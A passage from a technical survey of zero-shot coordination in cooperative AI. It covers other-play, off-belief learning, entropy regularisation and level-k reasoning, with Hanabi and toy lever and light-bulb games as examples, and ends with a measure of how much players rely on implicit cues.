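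The self-play bot played well with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, averaging 20.99 in cross-play, but its games with people went badly. As with the Rainbow agents, agreement between runs of one training method poorly predicted how well an agent would play with outsiders.

### Two equally good answers

The argument that other-play is the best common method assumes that all policies with the highest other-play score are compatible. Treutlein and colleagues used a game with two levers and two rounds to show that this is false. Players earn 1 each time they pull the same lever and lose 1 each time they don't. After the first round, each player sees what the other did. Because the levers are interchangeable and the players are too, the players can't have a rule that one of them leads.

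As in the two-button game that illustrated Haller and Crawford's argument, the players can only choose at random until they match. They can then both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever.

Each plan works if both players follow it. They match in the first round half the time and then match again. The rest of the time they lose 1 and have an even chance in the second round, so their average total is

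½ (1 + 1) + ½ (−1 + 0) = ½

If one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second, and the average is

½ (1 − 1) + ½ (−1 + 0) = −½

Relabelling the levers doesn't turn "repeat" into "switch", because each player uses the same names throughout the game. An agent that trains with other-play therefore never meets a partner with the opposite plan. When Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 pairs with other-play, 51 per cent learned to repeat and 49 per cent to switch. Ten of the policies averaged −0.03 when they played with each other, about the score expected from coin tosses in both rounds.

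The problem depends on the number of levers. With ten levers, as with three buttons, repeating is the only good plan after a match. But larger games may contain many choices like the one between repeating and switching. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such choices, rather than imperfect training, may explain why other-play alone left a gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. The convention that every colour hint means "play your fifth card" fits this explanation, because shuffling the colours can't rule it out.

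### Breaking ties

Designers could prevent this clash by agreeing on how to choose among equally good policies. In the solution that Treutlein and colleagues tested, each designer trains several policies with other-play, then scores them with a neural network that all the designers share. The network's weights are random and fixed. It scores records of each policy's games, written in a form that doesn't depend on the names of the levers. Each designer keeps the policy whose games have the highest average score.

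The network can favour any plan, as long as every designer has at least one policy that follows it. A designer who trains two policies will have no such policy about a quarter of the time, while one who trains eight will have none about once in 256 attempts. The average cross-play score rose from −0.03 with one policy to 0.14 with two, 0.48 with four and 0.50 with eight. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal for designers who share a method but no labels.

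Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless consider it an unsatisfactory solution to zero-shot coordination, because the network's preference is arbitrary. Of the 20 networks they tried, each with different random weights, only four favoured repeating, which they consider the more reasonable plan. Two designers with different networks could therefore still clash. To be safe, the designers would have to share a network, which comes close to agreeing on the convention itself. Treutlein and colleagues accept that this could work if a central authority recommended one network for many different games. Designers might also share a natural preference, for example for simplicity, that favours repeating.

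Treutlein and colleagues think that in some games, all the policies with the highest other-play score are unreasonable. Their example is a game with a third round in which only one player has anything to do. This means the players are no longer interchangeable, so a pair can adopt a rule that a particular one of them changes levers after a miss, which earns 2 on average. But the task in the third round is no reason for one player rather than the other to change levers. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random after a miss. That earns only 1.5, so agents don't learn it from other-play, and a tie-breaking rule can't select it.

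They conclude that the problem should be redefined so that designers can share general ideas about how to train agents, but not labels, random numbers, parameters or code. They admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague.

### Agents from different implementations

Most experiments don't meet this standard, because they pair agents that come from the same program and differ only in their random numbers. In 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether this makes other-play look better than it is. They used Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 versions of an other-play program by varying details that programmers might choose differently, such as the type of neural network, the initial weights and how the learning rate changes over time, and trained eight policies with each version.

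Wolski and colleagues left out the eleven versions that scored below 5 in self-play. Among the rest, cross-play averaged 4.89 between policies from the same version and 4.85 between policies from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error. Testing within a single version therefore seems to be a reasonable substitute for testing across versions, at least for other-play in this game.

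This makes it less likely that the successes of other-play depend on shared code, but it doesn't answer the objection about ties. If policies from one program already disagree about whether to repeat or switch, policies from different programs can disagree just as often, leaving no gap between the two averages. One team also wrote all the versions, and programmers who knew only a written description of other-play might differ in ways that this team did not think to vary.

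### Learning which policies are equivalent

Other-play also requires someone to list the game's symmetries, and the list can be incomplete. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found an example in OvercookedV2, a cooking game in which players have different information. Earlier researchers had applied other-play by swapping the ingredients, and their agents averaged 47 points in cross-play. Benintendi and colleagues found that agents were also forming conventions about fixed positions in the kitchen. When they changed the agents' view so that each saw the kitchen from its own position, other-play agents averaged 116.8 points.

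In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) had agents discover relabellings that turn the best self-play policies into other policies that score equally well. These include all ordinary symmetries, but also some relabellings that change the rules. Suppose two players can coordinate on an action that gives a reward of 1 immediately, or on another that gives the same reward a round later. The actions have different effects, so exchanging them is not a symmetry of the game. But both conventions give the same total reward, and two pairs could easily settle on different ones.

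The choice of relabellings involves a trade-off. Without any relabellings, other-play is the same as self-play. If they include every possible rearrangement of policies, the agent has to prepare for partners that play badly, and it ends up learning how best to play with a partner who acts at random. Muglich and colleagues try to include only partners that a sensible designer might produce.

For Hanabi, five simulated designers worked independently. Each trained six policies by self-play and tried 64 random swaps of two actions. For each swap, a neural network learned to relabel the observations so that the policies would still score well. Each designer kept the 11 best relabellings and used them for other-play.

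| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-play with all 120 colour shuffles | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The learned relabellings worked much better than the colour shuffles, even though the designers found them separately. This suggests that colour is only part of what is arbitrary in Hanabi conventions.

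The results in OvercookedV2 are less convincing. The learned relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. Agents paired with strangers still earned less than a tenth of what ordinary self-play partners earned. The method also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, because relabelling actions and observations can't turn "repeat" into "switch".

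### Preventing conventions from forming

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that agents often do not need a list of relabellings. Many training methods include a bonus for unpredictable behaviour so that agents keep exploring. The bonus is a coefficient α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Researchers usually keep α small, but Forkel and colleagues tried much larger values.

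A single round with two levers shows why this matters. A match pays 1 and a miss pays 0. Suppose Bob happens to pull the left lever with probability ½ + ε, where ε is small. The left lever is then worth 2ε more to Alice than the right one. With the entropy bonus, her best response is to pull it with probability of about

½ + ε/(2α)

If α is less than ½, Alice leans to the left more strongly than Bob did. This gives him a reason to lean further, and a convention develops. If α is more than ½, she leans less strongly than he did, and both drift back to choosing at random. The bonus counteracts self-play's tendency to turn accidental leanings into conventions.

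Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of the kind they study has a threshold for α. Above it, training leads to the same policy from every starting point, and that policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof assumes that agents store a separate probability for every action in every situation and adjust these probabilities smoothly and without error. An earlier version of the paper also covered the noisy, step-by-step updates of real training, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now present it as a conjecture.

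A high α leaves agents acting partly at random, which would hurt their play in a real game. So after training, Forkel and colleagues have each agent always take its most probable action. The table shows the results in Hanabi with a standard learning algorithm.

| Players | Cross-play with α = 0.01 | Cross-play with higher α | Self-play with higher α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.48 |
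| Three | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.48 |
| Four | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.34 |
| Five | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.32 |

The higher value was 0.08 with five players and 0.05 otherwise. The two-player score exceeded the previous record of 24.30, set with off-belief learning, a method that builds on the literal information in actions. These results show that poor cross-play depends heavily on one setting, though in 2020 it had looked like a general weakness of self-play. They also show that self-play can produce compatible Hanabi agents without anyone telling them that the colours are interchangeable.

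Pairs could hardly score this well using only literal information, so the agents probably share some implicit cues that emerge in every run. A partner trained differently might not have learned those cues.

High entropy can also prevent agents from learning a good policy. Forkel and colleagues tested versions of the light-bulb game in which quitting earns 1 point. When removing the wall lost them 3 points, agents learned to do so and earned 7. When it lost them 8, they quit, although removing the wall would have earned them 2. The value of α that prevented them from developing a code also made Bob guess at random too often during training, even when he could see the animal, so Alice learned that showing it to him wasn't worth the lost points. In Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores became equal only when α was so high that the agents could hardly learn.

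The game with two levers and two rounds is another difficult case. If both players choose at random in both rounds, neither lever is ever better than the other, so neither player has a reason to change. According to the theorem, only one outcome is possible above the threshold, so this must be it. Agents would no longer clash because one repeats its choice while the other switches, but they would average 0, when either plan could have earned them 0.5.

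### When players need a convention

Benintendi and colleagues designed a game in which players must agree on something arbitrary. Two agents have seven steps to prepare before they try to pick the same card out of five. During other-play training, each agent sees the colours and positions in a different random arrangement. Self-play agents always succeeded with their own partners but did no better than chance with others. Other-play agents did no better than chance even with their own partners, and high entropy didn't raise cross-play above chance either. These methods discourage arbitrary choices but don't give the players another way to agree on a card.

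Benintendi and colleagues therefore let each agent see which cards its partner's network was attending to, and trained the agents to attend to the same card. Partners could then settle on a card during the preparatory steps, much as people might by following each other's gaze. Agents picked the same card 87 per cent of the time with their own partners and 82 per cent of the time with unfamiliar partners. Without the random arrangements of other-play, the agents again formed private conventions, and their agreement with unfamiliar partners fell to chance. The comparison with the other methods is uneven because agents without this view could not observe their partners at all before choosing.

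## Off-belief learning and the value of literal information, from 2021

Shuffling the colours stops agents from giving red and blue different private meanings, but agents can still disagree about whether to signal with colours or ranks. Suppose the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and Bob has just drawn the red 3. Alice can get him to play it by saying "three" or "red", as long as he knows which kind of hint means "play". No symmetry of Hanabi turns ranks into colours, so agents can settle on either rule without breaking a symmetry.

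Hu and colleagues (2021) found that most agents trained with other-play use ranks for this purpose. Only one of the 12 agents in the original experiment had used colours. To produce more agents like it, they gave extra reward for colour hints during the first half of training. These "Colour Bots" averaged 4.05 points with ordinary other-play agents, which averaged 21.77 with each other. The extra reward also gave the Colour Bots other arbitrary habits, so the clash between ranks and colours may not explain the whole drop.

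The same paper introduced off-belief learning, which doesn't need a list of symmetries. Agents first draw only literal information from each other's actions, then add implicit cues one level at a time.

### Separate assumptions about the past and the future

An agent needs to know how its partner chose earlier actions, because that determines what those actions reveal about the hidden cards. It also needs to predict what its partner will do next. In self-play, the agent uses the policy it is learning for both purposes. In off-belief learning, it interprets the past as if everyone had followed a fixed policy π₀, but plans as if everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on.

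Let τ be everything the agent has seen and done, and let w be a possible full history of the game, including the cards the agent can't see. Let V₁(w) be the average score still to come if everyone follows π₁ from that point. The agent values its position at

V(τ) = Σ_w P(w | τ, π₀) · V₁(w)

The probabilities come from the old policy and the values from the new one. The agent calculates the value of each action a in the same way, by averaging over the possible histories the score it would get if it took a and everyone then followed π₁. If Q(a | τ) is this value, the new policy is

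π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b | τ)/T)

T is a positive number called the temperature. When T is low, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and it chooses actions of equal value equally often.

The simplest choice for π₀ is a policy that acts at random. A hint makes a hand more probable only if the partner was more likely to give it with that hand than with others. A random partner would give it equally often with any hand it fits, so only the literal information remains. When Bob hears that one of his cards is red, as in the earlier example, the chance that the card is playable therefore stays at 30 per cent instead of rising to 81.

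The policy π₁ chooses useful hints rather than random ones, because it is optimized on the assumption that the partner will make good use of their literal content. Hu and colleagues prove that if π₀ ignores private information, then as T approaches zero, π₁ makes the best choice at every turn for players who draw only literal information from each other's actions.

A random Hanabi player doesn't quite meet this condition. A hint must match at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand. Suppose Bob holds five cards of different ranks, exactly one of them red. If the other four are blue, Alice has seven legal hints, which with five plays and five discards makes 17 possible actions. If the other four are of four different colours, she has 20. A random Alice is therefore slightly more likely to say "red" in the first case, so the hint gives Bob a little more than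 its literal information. In simulations with such hints, Fukushima and colleagues found that plays failed 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points less often than expected from literal information alone.

### Why separate runs should agree

In self-play, the meaning of a hint and the way agents use it depend on each other, so many codes work equally well. Fixing π₀ removes this circular dependence. Hu and colleagues use this to prove, working backwards from the end of the game, that each choice of π₀ and T leads to exactly one π₁.

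1. On the last turn, the player's beliefs about hidden cards depend only on π₀ and the rules. Each action therefore has a single value, and the formula for π₁ gives a single set of probabilities.
2. On the turn before, the beliefs again depend only on π₀, and the first step has settled what will happen next. Each action again has a single value.
3. The same argument applies to every earlier turn, back to the first.

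The temperature makes agents choose equally good actions with equal probability. Without it, agents from different runs could break ties differently. The proof also assumes that players take turns and that the game has a maximum length.

Designers who agree on π₀ and T can therefore do the calculation separately, and their agents will play together as well as agents from a single run. The designers can then repeat the process with π₁ as the new fixed policy. The level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them, the level-3 agent does the same with level 2, and so on.

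Hu and colleagues prove that moving up a level lowers the self-play score by at most t·T/e, where t is the maximum number of turns, T is the temperature and e is about 2.718. This bound shrinks to zero as the temperature does. If the process reaches a policy that reproduces itself, no player can gain more than that bound by deviating while the others keep to the policy.

### Level-k reasoning and the light-bulb game

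Level-k reasoning, an older idea from behavioural economics, also starts from a random policy. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a partner who acts at random, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In a variant called cognitive hierarchy, each level responds to a mixture of all the levels below. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) points out that these methods should in principle also give a single result if everyone starts from the same random policy. But they use the lower-level policy both to interpret the partner's past actions and to predict future ones.

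This makes a large difference in the light-bulb game. A level-1 Alice expects Bob to quit, say "cat" or say "dog" with equal probability, whatever he sees. Using the bulb then earns an average of (0.5 + 10 − 10)/3, or about 0.17. Removing the wall costs 5 and doesn't improve Bob's guess. Her best move is therefore to quit.

In off-belief learning, Bob treats the state of the bulb as uninformative, so if he sees only the bulb, he quits and takes 0.5. If he sees the animal, he names it and earns 10. Alice plans assuming he will act this way.

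| Alice's action | Value if Bob will act at random | Value if Bob will follow the policy being learned |
|---|---|---|
| Light the bulb or leave it off | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Remove the wall | −4.83 | 5 |
| Quit | 1 | 1 |

Hu and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and paired them with each other. The self-play agents earned 10 when their codes matched and −10 when they didn't. The agents at the first level of off-belief learning removed the wall to show the animal and earned 5 with every partner. Those at the first level of a cognitive hierarchy quit the game. Agents at higher levels of the hierarchy learned arbitrary codes, which again earned 10 or −10, without first learning to show the animal.

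Level-k reasoning explains why level 1 quits, but not why the higher levels failed to show the animal. A level-1 Bob who sees the animal will name it, since that is best even if Alice removed the wall by accident. Exact calculation shows that a level-2 Alice responding to him should therefore remove the wall. The codes probably came from errors in training.

In turn-based games where nothing is hidden, off-belief learning finds the best policy at level 1, because the players don't need to infer anything from the past. A cognitive hierarchy may need as many levels as the game has moves, because players at its first level assume their partner's later moves will be random.

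### How small errors grow at higher levels

In theory, agents trained at higher levels of off-belief learning should also show the animal, because a level-1 Alice has no reason to light the bulb more often for a cat than for a dog. But Hu and colleagues found that agents from separate runs became less alike at higher levels. Some situations are so rare that agents learn little about them, and each additional level can amplify the resulting errors.

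For example, suppose the temperature is 0.01 and a level-1 Alice mistakenly values lighting the bulb for a cat at 0.52 instead of 0.50. She almost never lights it for either animal, since removing the wall is worth 5, but she is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to light it for a cat as for a dog. A level-2 Bob who sees the light infers an 88 per cent chance that the animal is a cat, so he says "cat". A level-2 Alice can now earn 10 by lighting the bulb for a cat. In another run, the error might favour the dog and lead to the opposite code.

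With a temperature of 1, the same error would leave Bob only 50.5 per cent sure of a cat, too little to act on. Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature as a possible remedy.

### Training with redrawn hands

Hanabi is too large for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues first train a neural network, the belief model, on games played by π₀. The network learns to predict a player's own hand, card by card, from what the player has seen. New agents then play together and learn from each turn as follows.

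1. Alice chooses an action in the real game, such as playing her newest card.
2. The belief model draws a hand that she might hold if all earlier actions had come from π₀.
3. The program makes a copy of the game in which she holds that hand, and carries out her action there.
4. Bob responds in the copy according to the current version of π₁.
5. The points from both moves, plus the estimated value of Alice's next turn in the copy, become the value that the network learns for her action.
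6. The real game continues with her real cards.

Redrawing the hands prevents accidental habits from becoming codes. In self-play, Bob gains by noticing that Alice happens to say "red" more often when his newest card is playable. In off-belief learning with a random π₀, the program redraws Bob's hand before he learns whether his play was good. How often his card is playable then depends only on the hint's literal content, so he isn't rewarded for noticing her habit.

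Hu and colleagues point out that giving the agents the literal probabilities as an extra input would not have this effect, because the agents would still develop conventions and the probabilities would no longer match what their hints meant. They also considered letting π₀ play each game up to a certain turn before π₁ took over. This is correct in theory, but random players rarely reach the positions that matter to skilled ones.

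### The Hanabi ladder

Hu and colleagues trained agents up to level 4, with five runs at each level, and tested them with several kinds of partner. Rank Bot is an ordinary other-play agent. Clone Bot, a proxy for human players, learned to imitate people from 240,954 two-player games on Board Game Arena. It averages 21.01 points when paired with a copy of itself. All scores in the table use strict scoring.

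| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
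| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agents scored nearly 21 points without conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. In about 28 per cent of plays they knew only the rank, but Hu and colleagues found that these cards were safe whatever their colour. For instance, if both the red and green stacks have reached 2, a card that must be a red or green 3 is safe to play. The agents also gambled on unknown cards late in the game when they had lives to spare, but not when they had only one left.

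The higher levels build their cues on the way level 1 gives hints. Level 1 names either a card's colour or its rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card that is safe to play. The order has no agreed meaning, but level 2 can draw conclusions from it based on how level 1 chooses. Level 2's hints then follow a more pronounced pattern, which level 3 can use.

Fukushima and Puphal attribute most of the change across levels to agents gradually adopting one rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. At level 1, agents made 18 per cent of their plays immediately after a colour hint about the card played. At level 5, which Hu and colleagues released but did not report on, the share was 40 per cent.

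Separate runs arrive at this rule because they all start from the same random policy, but it is still a convention, and it works best with partners that use colours in a similar way. From level 1 to level 4, the average score with Colour Bot rose by more than eight points. With Rank Bot, the average score peaked at level 2 and then fell, so a higher level does not always play better with a given partner.

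The level-4 agents scored almost twice as much with Clone Bot as other-play agents did. Clone Bot hints at both colours and ranks, depending on the situation. Hu and colleagues found that the highest level of off-belief learning was the most similar to Clone Bot in how much agents knew about the cards they played. But the level-1 agents scored about seven points less with Clone Bot than with each other. Even if an agent takes hints literally, it can't stop its partner from reading too much into the hints it gives.

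With three players, off-belief learning's highest cross-play score was 23.02, compared with 17.36 for other-play. But its highest score with Clone Bots, reached at level 2, was 14.09, not far above other-play's 12.18.

Results with imitators depend heavily on the imitator. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested the released level-4 agent with newer human proxies, and it averaged 21.04 points. Other-play averaged 13.91 with these proxies, and the proxies averaged 22.76 among themselves. The new proxies had learned from a different online community, and further training had taught them to avoid losing all their lives. Since the agent was not new, its higher score reflects the change of partners. In *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans*, Hu, Wu and Foerster report anecdotally that many human Hanabi players found these agents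 more intuitive than earlier ones.

### What the levels suggest about implicit cues

A rough estimate of how much implicit cues add is the difference in score between levels 1 and 4, which is 3.18 points in self-play and 2.91 in cross-play. In self-play, level 1 falls 4.08 points short of a perfect score and level 4 only 0.90, so the cues seem to close more than three quarters of the gap. The self-play difference is similar with three players, at 2.86 points. Literal information therefore accounts for most of the score in Hanabi, whereas in the light-bulb game a shared code doubles the score from 5 to 10.

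Some of the difference may come from training rather than cues. To save time, Hu and colleagues could start each level from the networks of the level below, so the higher levels had more training. A later version in *Off-Team Learning* (2022), by Cui, Hu and colleagues, scored 21.61 in cross-play at level 1 and 24.30 at level 5, a difference of only 2.7 points. Nobody knows exactly what the best possible literal policy would score.

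The difference is also between two complete ways of playing. Level-1 agents have learned to manage without cues, but an agent that relies on cues would do worse if it suddenly lost them. Fukushima and Puphal tested this with level-5 agents, which normally averaged about 24.1 points. When the agents couldn't play a card immediately after a colour hint about it, their score fell by 2.03 points, and they often played the card a turn later. When they couldn't play any card known only from a colour hint, their score fell by 5.77 points, to below the level-1 score. Agents that could retrain would probably lose less.

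The value of a cue also depends on the partner. The cues that agents add between levels 2 and 4 raise cross-play scores by about half a point but lower scores with Rank Bot by 1.5 points. The levels don't cover every cue that people use, either. Experienced players sometimes point to one card to get a partner to play another, as in the finesse, but Fukushima and Puphal found that even level-5 agents rarely play this way. They suggest that an agent may be unable to learn such hints if it interprets every action as the choice of a fixed lower-level policy.

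### Beliefs outside their training data

The uniqueness theorem assumes correct beliefs, but the belief model only estimates them. It is trained on games played by one level and then applied to games played by the next. The mismatch is greatest at level 1, where the model has been trained only on random games, which score close to zero, and is applied to games that score about 20.

Cui and colleagues made this problem easier to see by giving players two lives instead of three. They also removed a check that normally rejects hands that contradict the hints. During training at level 1, the belief model then produced a possible hand only 83 per cent of the time. To address this, they trained the model partly on situations from the next level's games. In each one, the model draws a hand, the lower-level policy chooses an action for the resulting position, and the model learns from what follows.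 The model therefore learns about the new situations but still interprets actions as the lower level's choices.

| Cross-play with two lives and no check | Original belief model | Retrained belief model |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 16.71 | 21.15 |
| Level 2 | 21.24 | 23.48 |
| Level 3 | 22.53 | 23.83 |

The retrained model produced possible hands more than 99.5 per cent of the time. It helped less with the usual check in place, but still raised the level-1 score from 20.17 to 21.05.

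The agents themselves can also meet unfamiliar situations when they play with strangers. In the standard game with three lives, Cui and colleagues found that ordinary off-belief learning scored 24.10 in cross-play at level 3 but fell to 23.99 at level 5. They therefore let agents practise with partners from neighbouring levels. The agents learned only from their own turns and still interpreted past actions as those of the level below. With both changes, cross-play scores kept improving and reached 24.30 at level 5. Cui and colleagues describe their methods as heuristics that don't converge to the exact solution.

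In 2025, Forkel and colleagues trained their own version of off-belief learning up to level 6 and also reached 24.30. Self-play with high entropy did slightly better and needed about a sixth of the computing time. With three players, their level-4 agents scored 24.47, well above the original 23.02.

High entropy does not fully replace off-belief learning, though. In the light-bulb game where removing the wall carried a penalty of 8, high-entropy agents quit, but agents trained with exact off-belief learning would still remove the wall, because Alice can count on Bob to name the animal he sees.

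Wolski and colleagues leave open how well off-belief learning agents from different programs would agree, though they found that other-play was robust to such differences in Yokai. The theorem guarantees agreement between exact calculations, but different networks could make different errors, which higher levels could amplify.

### Players who move at the same time

The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply when players act simultaneously. If two players each pull one of two levers and score a point if they match, neither has an earlier move to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either lever. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in order but hiding the first from the second player. The second player then assumes that the first acted according to π₀. The designers would have to agree on the order, since it can change the result.

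This restores uniqueness, but the result can be poor. In the game with nine levers that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9, the second player assumes the first pulled one of the ten at random. The 0.9 lever then seems worth 0.09 and each of the others 0.1. At a low temperature, the second player picks one of the nine at random, and the first player, who expects this, does the same. They earn about 0.11 on average, while other-play agents earn 0.9. Adding levels doesn't help, because a level-2 player assumes the partner chose among the same nine levers.

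The method also fails in Treutlein and colleagues' game with two levers and two rounds. After a match, a player who expects the partner's hidden choice to be random has no reason to prefer repeating its choice to switching. Both players choose at random in each round and score 0 on average, as they do with high entropy.

### Conventions that form during play

Off-belief learning fixes the interpretation of past actions before the agents meet, so an agent can't adopt a convention it discovers with a new partner. In Hayler and colleagues' ten-round version of the light-bulb game, a level-1 agent would treat its partner's signals as random in every round, however consistent they had been. It would keep revealing the answer and earn 50 in total, compared with an average of 90 for players who learn a code from the first round.

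Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions mid-game, and that handling this will require fundamentally new methods. According to Dizdarević and colleagues, a 2023 study by Nekoei and colleagues found that zero-shot coordination algorithms generally adapt poorly to new partners.

Cui and colleagues tried to prepare agents for a particular partner by training them on 3,200 of its recorded games. This raised the average score with Rank Bot from 14.47 to 15.66, and with Clone Bot from 16.19 to 16.64. The agents also made the final, losing mistake 25 per cent less often with Rank Bot and 29 per cent less often with Clone Bot. But before this training, Clone Bot had made that mistake in almost nine out of ten of the games they lost together. Preparing the agent better does little to reduce the partner's errors, whether those come from misreading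 hints or from playing weakly.

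## Measuring how much players rely on implicit cues

A drop in score when teams exchange members shows that the players relied on conventions. To find out which signals failed and how often the players had used them, researchers have to examine individual messages and plays.

### Informative messages that nobody uses

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two requirements for communication. A sender shows positive signalling if its messages depend on what it has seen or on what it does. A receiver shows positive listening if the messages change its behaviour. Lowe and colleagues found that agents sometimes signal to a partner who isn't listening, even though they would seem to have no reason to.

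Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent chooses one of two, four or eight actions, with payoffs set by the combination of actions. Unlike in Hanabi, the agents' interests only partly overlapped. In each round, both agents saw new random payoffs, and each could send a message without penalty before acting. The messages came to carry information about the sender's next action. The researchers measured this with a quantity that is zero when messages and actions are unrelated, and it averaged 0.20 in the smallest games. They then trained other agents in the same way but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The measure was still 0.20, even though the agents' own messages could no longer affect anything.

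This happened because the agents used the same neural network to choose both actions and messages. As the network learns to group situations by the action they require, its messages tend to follow the same grouping, even if they are never trained. When Lowe and colleagues gave the agents a separate network for messages, the measure fell to 0.03.

One way to test whether the receiver listens is to change a message, keep everything else in the game the same, and measure how much the receiver's action probabilities change. In 89 per cent of the smallest games and almost all of the largest, changing the message made practically no difference.

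A test of whether a receiver uses messages should keep the rest of the game the same. Suppose a receiver always gives the best response to an honest message, but the best response depends on the payoffs. Over many random payoff tables, it will choose each action equally often after every message, so counting its actions after each message would wrongly suggest that it ignores them. Removing the messages from trained agents can make useless messages seem useful, because a network may do worse with any unfamiliar input.

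*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) describes positive listening as a fairly weak requirement. Under Lowe and colleagues' definition, a receiver meets it if a single message changes its behaviour, even if the change does no good.

### The literal risk of a play

Hanabi players should respond to hints even if they take them literally, so listening alone is not evidence of an implicit cue. Researchers need to know how well the players would have done with literal information only. Fukushima and colleagues calculate this for each card that somebody plays. Their literal failure probability is the chance that the card doesn't fit, given only the hints so far and the cards the player can see. The convention gap compares these probabilities with what happened:

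convention gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Here N is the number of plays, p̂ᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i, and yᵢ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. The gap is positive when plays fail less often than literal information predicts.

In an example from the paper, Bob knows from hints that one of his cards is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Bob can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 across Alice's hand and the discard pile.

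| Possible card | Copies Bob can't see | Fits now? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | no |
| Red 4 | 1 | no |
| Red 5 | 1 | no |
| Blue 2 | 1 | no |
| Blue 3 | 0 | no |
| Blue 4 | 2 | yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | no |

Three of the eight unseen copies fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If players in such positions failed only one time in eight, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

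Counting copies is enough here because Bob knows nothing about the rest of his hand. If he did, the calculation would have to consider every hand that fits the hints, weighted by the number of ways to deal it. For example, if Bob knew from hints that another of his cards was the last unseen red 2, this card could not be the red 2, and its failure probability would rise to 5/7.

### When the gap must be zero

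Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the response they produce in the game. For a hint, the response is which cards it points to.
3. The player acts only on what has happened in the game, without peeking or receiving outside messages.

A partner can meet the second condition by picking one of the player's cards at random and tossing a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its rank. A partner who prefers to point out playable cards violates it.

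The proof covers every order of the deck that fits what the player has seen. These orders are equally likely at the start because the shuffle is fair. The second condition means that the partner would have been equally likely to act as they did under any of these orders, and the third means the same for the player, including the decision to play this card. The orders therefore remain equally likely, so the true chance of failure is the share of them in which the card doesn't fit, which is the literal failure probability. Each play either succeeds or fails, but the differences from this probability average out over many plays.

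The second condition is not met in the earlier example of a single red card. If Alice's hint is taken literally, the card has a 70 per cent chance of failing. Accounting for her preference for pointing out playable cards lowers this to 19 per cent, a gap of 51 points.

Fukushima and colleagues also checked the result by simulating 12 combinations of players that meet all three conditions. Over 2.06 million plays, the gap was −0.01 points.

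### Why a gap does not prove a convention

If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a lasting gap means the partner's choices conveyed information beyond their literal content. This is evidence of what Lowe and colleagues call positive signalling. The gap doesn't show that the player understood the signal or that the two shared a convention.

For example, one simulated player always plays the newest card that a hint has just pointed to. With a partner that hinted at random, about 71 per cent of its plays failed, as literal information predicted. With IGGI, the cautious bot that prefers to hint at playable cards, only 31.2 per cent failed, 15.5 points fewer than the 46.7 per cent that literal information predicted. The player followed the same rule with both partners. That rule happens to suit the way IGGI hints, but neither bot adopted its rule because of the other's.

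A gap of zero doesn't prove the opposite, either. Players who play only cards they are certain about have a gap of zero whatever their partner conveys. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When a level-1 off-belief agent played with a level-5 agent, its overall gap was only +0.1 points, but the gap was −19.5 points for cards no hint had pointed to and +2.5 for cards one hint had pointed to.

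### People, bots and off-belief agents

Fukushima and colleagues took 425 completed games between people from hanab.live, a website for playing Hanabi, after screening out bots. They also used 2,040 games from a 2017 study by Eger and colleagues, in which 228 people played with machine partners. For comparison, they simulated games between seven rule-based bots and between off-belief agents at levels 1 to 5.

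| Players | Failures predicted | Actual failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with machine partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
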